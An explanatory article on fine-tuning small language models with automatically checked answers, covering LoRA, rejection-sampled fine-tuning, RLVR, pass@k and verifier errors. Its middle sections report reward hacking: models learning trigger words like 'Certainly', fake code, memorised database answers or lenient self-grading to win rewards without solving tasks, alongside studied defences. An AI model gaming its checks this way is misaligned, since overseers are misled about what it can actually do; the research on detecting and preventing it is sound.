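# Training small language models on narrow tasks with automatically checked answers

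## What small models, narrow tasks and automatic checks are

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. General-purpose models handle almost any request, but many uses need only one skill. A developer can improve a small model at that skill without collecting worked answers from people. The model attempts a set of problems of one kind, a program marks each attempt, and the developer uses the marks to adjust the network.

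A small model has roughly 0.5 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), few enough that one or a few graphics processors can train and run it. A narrow task is one kind of problem with a fixed input format and a stated standard of success, such as turning an English question into a database query that returns the right rows. An automatic check is done by a program called a verifier, which takes a problem and an answer and returns a score, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

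Cost is the main reason to use small models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a model of that size, Qwen3-4B, on four data-centre processors in 5 to 12 hours per run. They chose this setting because many organisations have limited computing power and little labelled data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says several smaller models were released beside the large one to widen access and reduce energy use. Because small models need less hardware, a clinic can also run one on its own machine, without sending patient records to an outside company or needing a network connection.

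Whether the training is worthwhile depends on which training signal helps and how much the model can improve. The signal could be the verifier's verdict alone, a larger model's worked answers or judgments, or a person's corrections. Repeated rounds might teach the model new skills, or they might only make it reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Either way, it may still perform worse than a much larger model.

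### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A completion is one full output for one problem, including any written reasoning. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

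At each step, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, commonly in one of two ways. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen three times in ten on average. Before sampling, the software can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most probable tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Suppose a model stating a count gives "16" a probability of 0.5, "17" 0.3 and "33" 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and 2 changes them to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always picks the most probable token, here "16".

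Training on a model's own answers requires sampling, because greedy decoding would return the same completion every time and leave nothing to compare. Testing often uses greedy decoding, since a user normally wants one answer. Bauer and colleagues sampled eight completions per counting problem at temperature 1.0 during training, then tested with greedy decoding.

### Fine-tuning, and a cheap form of it

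A model acquires its general command of language during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Pretraining large commercial models can take months, while fine-tuning for a new task takes minutes to hours, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

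The plainest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target texts. For a set of problems x with target texts y, it adjusts the parameters to maximise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

that is, the log-probability of each target token given the problem and the target tokens before it, added up over the whole set. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes −0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it contributes −0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness. SFT will teach a model to reproduce a wrong solution as faithfully as a right one, so everything depends on who or what chose the targets.

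Updating every parameter takes a great deal of memory, because the usual optimisers store extra numbers for each parameter that they train. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and learn only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. If W₀ is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million weights. At rank 64, B and A together hold 512,000, about 3 percent as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ so that the tuned model runs no slower than the original.

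Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices. One base model can therefore serve many narrow tasks, each with its own small file. Bauer and colleagues used rank 64 on all the linear layers of Qwen3-4B, which left about 100 million parameters to train out of 4 billion. They justify the choice by citing a 2025 finding by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at low ranks.

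### A counting problem and the training loop

One task that Bauer and colleagues built illustrates all the parts. In a sample problem, the model must take the integers from 1 to 100, keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 3, and count what remains. The remaining numbers are the multiples of 6 from 6 to 96, so the answer is 16.

A program generates each problem by filling in a template with a range, one to four filters, up to three transformations of the numbers and a final operation such as a count, a sum or a median. It then carries out the same steps to compute the correct answer, so nobody has to write answers by hand. It can generate as many problems as a developer wants, easy or hard. The verifier searches the completion for the final number and compares it with the computed one. The task is simple but not trivial for a small model, since Qwen3-4B got only 31.3 percent of the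 counting test problems right before training.

Training starts with sampling. Suppose the model produces the following eight completions for the problem above (they are invented, but the mistakes are natural).

| Completions | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counts the multiples of 6 up to 96 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | halves the 33 multiples of 3 and rounds down | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | forgets to drop the odd numbers | 33 | 0 |
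| 2 | divides 100 by 6 and rounds up | 17 | 0 |
| 1 | stops after the first filter | 50 | 0 |

The verifier then assigns the scores in the last column. It checks only the final number, so the second completion passes even though its shortcut can give wrong answers. For the integers from 6 to 18, for example, halving the five multiples of 3 and rounding down gives 2, but the correct count is 3.

The next step depends on the method. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning (RFT) discards the six failures and runs SFT on the two completions that passed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses all eight, making completions that scored well more likely and those that scored badly less likely. The updated model then attempts more problems, which are checked and used for further training.

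Memorising the answer "16" is useless, because the aim is a higher success rate on problems with other ranges and filters. Bauer and colleagues therefore kept 200 counting problems out of training for the test.

### Where the loop came from

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described an early form of this training, called "expert iteration", for the board game Hex. A slow search program finds good moves, a fast neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, credited that work as an inspiration and applied the loop to language. They had a model of 6 billion parameters write out reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated. The loop's basic weakness is that problems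 the model never solves contribute nothing to the training, so they showed the model the correct answers to such problems and had it reason backwards. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, named RFT, a simpler version with a single round of sampling. For reinforcement learning, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each completion against others for the same problem, and applied it to a model of 7 billion parameters. Later that year, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that a large model trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards, with no SFT beforehand, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Lambert, in *Reinforcement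 Learning from Human Feedback*, describes heavy use of RLVR as characteristic of the reasoning models that appeared from the end of 2024 onward.

### Measuring success: pass rate, greedy accuracy and pass@k

Sampling is random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The pass rate is the share of a model's completions for a problem that the verifier accepts. In the table above, it is 2 out of 8, or 0.25.

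Greedy accuracy is the share of test problems for which the single greedy completion is correct. It takes little compute to measure and is close to what a user sees, but it scores each problem only as right or wrong. A problem that the model solves in 60 percent of samples may therefore count as a full success, and one that it solves in 40 percent as a full failure. A modest shift in the underlying probabilities can flip many greedy answers at once, so a jump in greedy accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed as much.

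Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k completions is correct. With k = 1 it equals the average pass rate. Larger values of k measure whether the model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which popularised the measure, reports that a 12-billion-parameter programming model solved 28.8 percent of the paper's test problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent within 100 samples.

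Drawing k completions and seeing whether any passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct completion. With the eight completions above and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 possible groups, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them consist entirely of failures. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

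Putting the observed pass rate p from a few samples into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates pass@k on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. The expression is exact when p is the true pass rate, but underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. More samples reduce this bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@10 as about 0.94 for 50 correct completions out of 200, which matches this calculation, while the unbiased formula gives 0.95.

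*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) names two conditions for the estimate to hold: the n completions must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. Eight completions give almost no information about pass@8, since the formula returns 1 if any of them is correct. Treating the test cases run on one program as separate attempts, a mistake the paper criticises, violates the first condition. Temperature also affects pass@k. For a model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, where the samples vary more. A comparison of two models at one fixed temperature can therefore favour either of them, depending on k.

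How much a model can learn from its own attempts depends on the same arithmetic. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With eight samples per problem, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is almost 100 percent for the first, about 77 percent for the second and about 4 percent for the third. Most batches of eight on the hardest problem would therefore contain no correct answer to train on. Taking a hundred samples would raise the chance on that problem to about 39 percent.

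A high pass@k is directly useful only if a verifier can pick out the correct completion when the model is used. Pass@k also helps show what training changed. If pass@1 rises while pass@100 stays the same, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@100 suggests that it can now solve problems it couldn't before.

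## How verifiers judge an answer, and how models exploit their errors

A pass rate is the share of completions that a verifier accepts, and some of those may be wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Training uses the verifier's verdicts without correcting them, so both kinds of error affect what the model learns.

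### Six kinds of check

| Kind of verifier | What the program does | Example | An error it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | compares the answer with a stored one, character by character | "16" for the counting problem | rejects "16." because of the full stop |
| Mathematical equivalence | tests whether two expressions have the same value | accepts "0.5" where the stored answer is "1/2" | rejects a right answer in a notation it cannot read |
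| Unit tests | run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs | a sorting function, run on ten lists | accept a function that fails on an empty list, if no test includes one |
| Query execution | runs a database query and compares the rows with those of a reference query | the number of customers who bought groceries | accepts a query that counts something else and gets the same total |
| Simulator | carries out proposed actions in a model of the environment | a delivery route, checked for late arrivals | accepts a route that works only because the model leaves out traffic |
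| Proof checker | tests each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic | a proof in the language Lean | accepts a valid proof of a statement that misrepresents the problem |

Programs of the same kind can give very different results. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to maths problems without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and tested four common checker set-ups on them. The set-ups accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. With the default settings of one popular library, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. A developer could fix most of these by cleaning up the text before the comparison. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers because it treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 percent. It rejected every answer that was off by one when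 the correct value was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong. Proof checkers are very reliable about logic, but they cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

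When every problem needs its own verifier, a larger model can write them. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes programs, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that test proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One author judged 177 model outputs by hand, including 101 that the programs had accepted, and traced no error to a faulty verifier. That is encouraging, but a fault that affects one answer in 300 would more likely than not be absent from a sample of 177.

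### Reward models, judges and checklists

These programs all apply rules a developer can read. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on people's preferences to estimate how much they would like an answer. A language model used as a judge reads the problem and the answer and writes a verdict. Many papers also call such a judge a verifier, but its verdict can depend on an answer's wording as well as its correctness. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the answer was only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0 percent of the time.

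Some tasks have no exact check, so developers have to use a judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) simplifies judging by turning each request into a checklist. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", the judge answers a yes-or-no question about each requirement. The reward is the share of requirements met.

To measure what is lost without an exact check, Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters, on instructions that a program can also check. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, using a checklist, raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, from 73.9 to 85.0 percent. Training with exact rules as the reward raised it to 88.9 percent, so the checklist achieved about three-quarters of the gain from exact rules.

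Narrow questions also made the judge more accurate. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it rejected 52 percent of the right ones and accepted 34 percent of the wrong ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it marked 13 percent of the met requirements as violated and 28 percent of the violated ones as met.

With a weak fixed judge, the original Command R7B, training brought no improvement. When the model graded its own answers and training also changed the grader, its IFEval score fell to 55.1 percent within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The same parameters write and grade the answers, so training can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient. To counter this, they also trained the model on labelled verdicts and penalised it for approving failed responses. The best self-graded run then reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps,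 a much smaller gain than with an outside judge.

### How many accepted answers are right

Let p be the share of a model's completions that are truly right, which is the pass rate under a perfect verifier. Let a be the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and b the false negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. Of all completions, p(1−b) are right and accepted, while (1−p)a are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

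p(1−b) / (p(1−b) + (1−p)a)

Suppose both error rates are 5 percent. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95 percent. At p = 0.1 it gives 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68 percent. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the weaker model produces nine wrong answers for every right one, so a larger share of the accepted answers are false positives. The table adds two verifiers whose error rates Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

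| Share of completions that are right (p) | Both error rates 5% | Rule-based checker (a = 0, b = 10.4%) | Language-model judge (a = 33.6%, b = 16.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 100% | 71% |
| 10% | 68% | 100% | 22% |
| 1% | 16% | 100% | 2% |

False positives lower the share of accepted answers that are right much more than false negatives do here. With p = 0.1 and both error rates at 5 percent, that share is 68 percent. Removing every false negative would raise it to only 69 percent, while removing every false positive would raise it to 100. A developer who fine-tunes on accepted answers should therefore prefer a strict verifier and sample more completions to replace the right answers it rejects. The table holds error rates constant as problems get harder, which may be optimistic. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 0.6 percent of right answers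 on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent on the hardest.

For reinforcement learning, which also uses the rejected completions, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers matters more. Right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the gap is J = 1 − a − b. With both error rates at 5 percent, J is 0.9 whatever the value of p. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised version of GRPO in which errors occur at random. It predicts that the model improves if J is above zero, stays the same if J is zero, and gets worse if J is below zero. In this analysis, errors that leave J above zero slow learning but don't change the final accuracy.

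Gupta and Joshi's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the switch at J = 0. The prediction of equal final accuracy held up less well within a limited training run. At J = 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 percent with clean rewards. Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped.

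### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer can judge every answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning. For example, the halving shortcut from the counting example counts as a right answer under the formula.

Lucky guesses can make up most of the answers a verifier accepts. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 10 percent of four-option questions and picks an option at random on the rest. It will guess right on another 22.5 percent, so even with a perfect answer key, only about 31 percent of the accepted completions contain sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are rare when the final answer has many possible values, but a shortcut like the halving can still produce the right answer.

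Training can reinforce such shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule assigned to given examples. On up to 74 percent of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule after RLVR. A stricter check that also tests whether the rule still works after the objects are renamed would reject such lists. The survey reports that this type of check kept the measured reward close to the true one.

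### Why training magnifies a loophole

Every completion that uses a loophole earns a reward, which makes later completions more likely to use the same loophole, whereas random errors favour no particular behaviour.

A trick that fools the verifier can spread within a few rounds of training. Suppose 1 percent of completions use a trick that always passes, and the other 99 percent are honest attempts that pass one time in ten. If that pass rate stays constant and each new model reproduces the accepted completions in proportion, the trick's share rises to 9 percent after one round, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. If honest attempts passed nine times in ten, the trick would still make up less than 2 percent after three rounds. Loopholes therefore spread fastest on problems that the model can rarely solve.

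*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding loopholes to a correct verifier. The study trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add decimal numbers, a task where accuracy starts at about 20 percent and reaches about 90 percent with the correct verifier. One faulty verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy rose and then stalled. Another accepted any output containing "python". The model began to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", against 85.6 percent with the correct verifier.

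The difference depended mostly on how often the untrained model produced a trigger and whether outputs containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common triggers that tended to appear in bad answers caused collapse. Rare triggers that tended to appear in bad answers usually faded, because training strengthened other behaviour before the model had produced them often enough to reinforce them.

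The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to training results. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepts answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value with one that accepts them on one side only. The one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

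False negatives did less harm, even when they were extreme. With a verifier that rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Models can also exploit loopholes that nobody created on purpose. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge approved stock opening phrases, and after training, 94 percent of the model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:".

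### Database queries that are right by luck

Turning questions into database queries is a common narrow task. The usual verifier runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results, so a wrong query can pass if it happens to return the right answer on that database. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, give the example of a question about how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025. Their model counted distinct orders instead. Each buyer in that database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. On another version of the data, the right answer was 12 and the model's query returned 15.

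Faulty queries often pass by chance when a question concerns only a few rows. In synthetic shop databases with 50 customers, 29.2 percent of realistic faulty queries passed, compared with 0.8 percent in databases with 500.

To address this, Rai and colleagues also run the query on hidden copies of the database, usually two. A program makes each copy by changing the rows that the question depends on. One copy might add new customers, which changes the correct answer and exposes a query that returns a number seen earlier. Another might add a second order for an existing customer, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but exposes a query that counts orders. The strict form of the reward requires a match on every database. The mean form requires a match on the original, then gives a reward equal to the share of copies that match.

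The first test of the strict reward used fixed queries for 1,302 questions. Some were hacks, meaning queries built to cheat, for example by returning a memorised answer or selecting rows by memorised ID numbers.

| Type of query | Number | Accepted on one database | Accepted with hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic faulty queries | 1,814 | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Deliberate hacks | 2,839 | 54.1% | 1.9% |
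| Correct queries | 2,847 | 100% | 100% |

The copies therefore stopped almost all the cheating and a little under half of the honest mistakes, without adding false negatives. A single database as large as the original and both copies combined accepted fewer honest mistakes (7.8 percent), but it still accepted every memorised answer and every memorised ID.

A better verifier did not reliably produce a better model. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, which has 3.35 billion parameters, on 353 scripted examples and then trained it with GRPO for 60 steps, using either the single-database reward or the mean form of the new reward. They repeated each run with three random seeds and counted a test query as correct only if it matched on five databases. Accuracy averaged 11.7 percent with the old reward and 8.4 percent with the new one, compared with 9.4 percent before reinforcement learning.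 In the three pairs of runs, the new reward changed accuracy by −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points relative to the old one, so the experiment cannot show which reward trains better. On Spider, a public benchmark, models trained with the new reward scored 1.6 points higher, which was also within the variation between seeds.

The likely reason is that the two rewards seldom differed. During training, 84 to 88 percent of completions passed on the original database, and only 5 to 8 percent of those passes were lucky. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed the harder test questions 14.5 percent of the time on one database and 9.4 percent on all five, so about a third of its accepted queries were wrong, close to the formula's result for a weak model.

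Another pair of runs used 36 training questions on which most passes were lucky. The share of completions that passed by luck grew from 59 to 73 percent under the single-database reward and stayed at about 53 percent under the strict form of the new reward. Final accuracy was still similar, at 7.1 and 6.3 percent respectively. Good evidence supports using the hidden copies to audit a reward, which takes about a millisecond per completion, but their value for training remains unproven.

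### Checking only some of the answers

An accurate check may take too much time or compute to run on every completion. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) tested whether occasional accurate checks can keep a model from exploiting a flawed reward that takes less compute. The half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30 percent of the time. Half of the flawed reward came from a small classifier that estimated whether the model's answer was right, and the other half was given to any answer that matched the suggestion. An exact program checked a random fraction of the answers.

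How the checks enter the reward mattered a great deal. The obvious method, using the true score where there is one and the proxy reward elsewhere, still rewards copying. If a wrong, copied answer has a proxy reward of 0.6 and the program checks 5 percent of answers, the copied answer earns 0.6 in 95 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.57 on average.

Wang's correction makes each check count for the answers that nobody checked:

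reward = cheap reward + (true score − cheap reward) / share checked

The second term applies only to checked answers. The copied answer earns 0.6 when unchecked, but when checked it earns 0.6 − 0.6/0.05 = −11.4. Its average reward is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 11.4 = 0, which is its true score. The average equals the true score however inaccurate the reward for unchecked answers is, but an inaccurate one makes individual rewards vary more.

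| Reward | Answers checked | Final accuracy | Answers matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | none | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Simple substitution | 5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| Simple substitution | 20% | 44.8% | 85.3% |
| Checked answers only | 5% | 97.5% | 31.7% |
| Corrected cheap reward | 5% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| True score for every answer | 100% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

With the proxy reward alone, the model learned to copy almost every suggestion, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8 percent. Making the penalty for drifting from the original model ten times stronger slowed the decline, and accuracy ended at 79.8 percent. Checking 5 percent of answers, the lowest rate Wang tried, prevented the collapse when the reward weighted the checks correctly. A refined version, which kept adjusting the proxy reward to past checks and checked uncertain answers more often, reached 98.1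 percent with about 1,290 checks, compared with 25,600 for full verification.

Training on the checked answers alone ended almost as high, so the classifier's reward mainly made learning faster, and fitting the classifier took 4,096 checked answers beforehand. The results come from three seeds per setting, one easy task and a loophole that Wang built in, but they fit with what Egashira and colleagues found when they alternated their faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier on every second step prevented the "python" collapse, but using it on every tenth step did not. Like simple substitution, alternation leaves the wrong rewards in place on the remaining steps.

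### Scores that rise under random rewards

Scores sometimes rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several such rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Rewarding each completion on a coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any completion with an answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8.

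A verifier that tosses a coin accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero and the theory of random errors predicts no progress. The gains depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Under uninformative rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

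Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's existing tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when it did this and 28.0 percent when it did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the frequency of this behaviour from 65 to over 90 percent. In a 2026 revision, they attribute the increase to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can strengthen behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards are random.

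Later work suggests another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment on newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones gave at most small, unstable gains, partly from learning the answer format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo, and only a marginal gain on a test free of leaked problems.

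Memorisation may not fully explain why random rewards help, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from them in some models outside the Qwen family. It argues that clipping works by making the model's outputs less varied, because its direct bias is too small to teach the model anything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with a maths instruction. On this account, random updates can bring out a useful behaviour if the model already has it and the prompt calls for it.

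The model's score before training can also be misleadingly low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*, overstate the gains from reinforcement learning because they test the original model under unfavourable conditions. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even an irrelevant prompt could considerably raise the Qwen model's score before any reinforcement learning.

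The explanations are compatible, and the studies differ too much in models and prompts to show how much each contributes. The controls consistently show that a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. This affects much of the research, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Narrow tasks with freshly generated problems, such as the counting task, avoid leaked answers, and researchers can use random and format rewards as controls.

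## Fine-tuning on a model's own verified answers

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its own completions that the verifier accepts. The developer needs no reinforcement learning software and can read the examples before training on them. Most of the design work is choosing which accepted answers to keep, because a model produces far more of them for easy problems than for hard ones.

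### The algorithm

One round has five steps:

1. Sample k completions for each training problem, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. Run the verifier and discard the completions it rejects.
3. Remove duplicates, leaving one completion for each distinct way of solving the problem.
4. Cap the number per problem: if more than m completions remain, keep only m.
5. Run SFT on what is left, usually starting from the original model.

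Developers often change or skip steps 3 and 4. Yuan and colleagues, who named the method, removed duplicates but set no cap. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight calculations each. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 completions per problem at temperature 0.7. Their program rejected completions with a wrong final answer or a wrong intermediate calculation. It treated two solutions as duplicates if they contained the same equations in the same order, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different. They added the remaining completions to the human solutions and trained the original model on both.

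| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy with RFT | Correct completions per problem, out of 100 | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Almost nine in ten of its attempts were correct, but the correct solutions varied little. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the model had already trained on the same problems.

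Keeping duplicate solutions gave similar accuracy to removing them but made training much slower. Sampling more solutions also had diminishing returns. For LLaMA 7B, the number of distinct solutions per problem rose from 2.2 with 12 samples to only 5.25 with 100. Three samples per problem were enough to raise accuracy by about 2 points.

### STaR, ReST and ReST-EM

Three related methods from 2022 and 2023 differ from RFT mainly in how they handle failed problems and where each round of training starts.

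| Method | Attempts per problem | After a failure | Model that each round trains | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | one, greedy | tries again with the answer as a hint | the original | many |
| RFT (2023) | up to 100, sampled | moves on | the original | one |
| ReST (2023) | several, sampled | moves on | the latest | several |
| ReST-EM (2023) | 32 or 64, sampled | moves on | the original | several |

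When GPT-J failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the answer as a hint, then left the hint out of the resulting training example, as though the model had found the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them. The same model scored 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, hints added solutions for only 0.5 percent of the training problems, and accuracy rose from 10.1 to 10.7 percent.

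A model given the correct answer as a hint can write a justification that doesn't support it. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried hints in early experiments and got many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, so they left hints out of ReST-EM. Zelikman and colleagues saw the same problem when they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 instead of using hints. They also warned that tasks where a guess is often right, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor explanations.

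Gulcehre and colleagues proposed ReST for rewards on a continuous scale. They fine-tuned several times on each batch of samples and raised the score needed for inclusion each time. A rising threshold makes no difference when the verifier returns only 0 or 1, so ReST-EM drops it, along with the human-written examples that ReST mixed in. Singh and colleagues also compared continuing to train the latest model against restarting from the original. Both did about equally well on programming problems like those used in training, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

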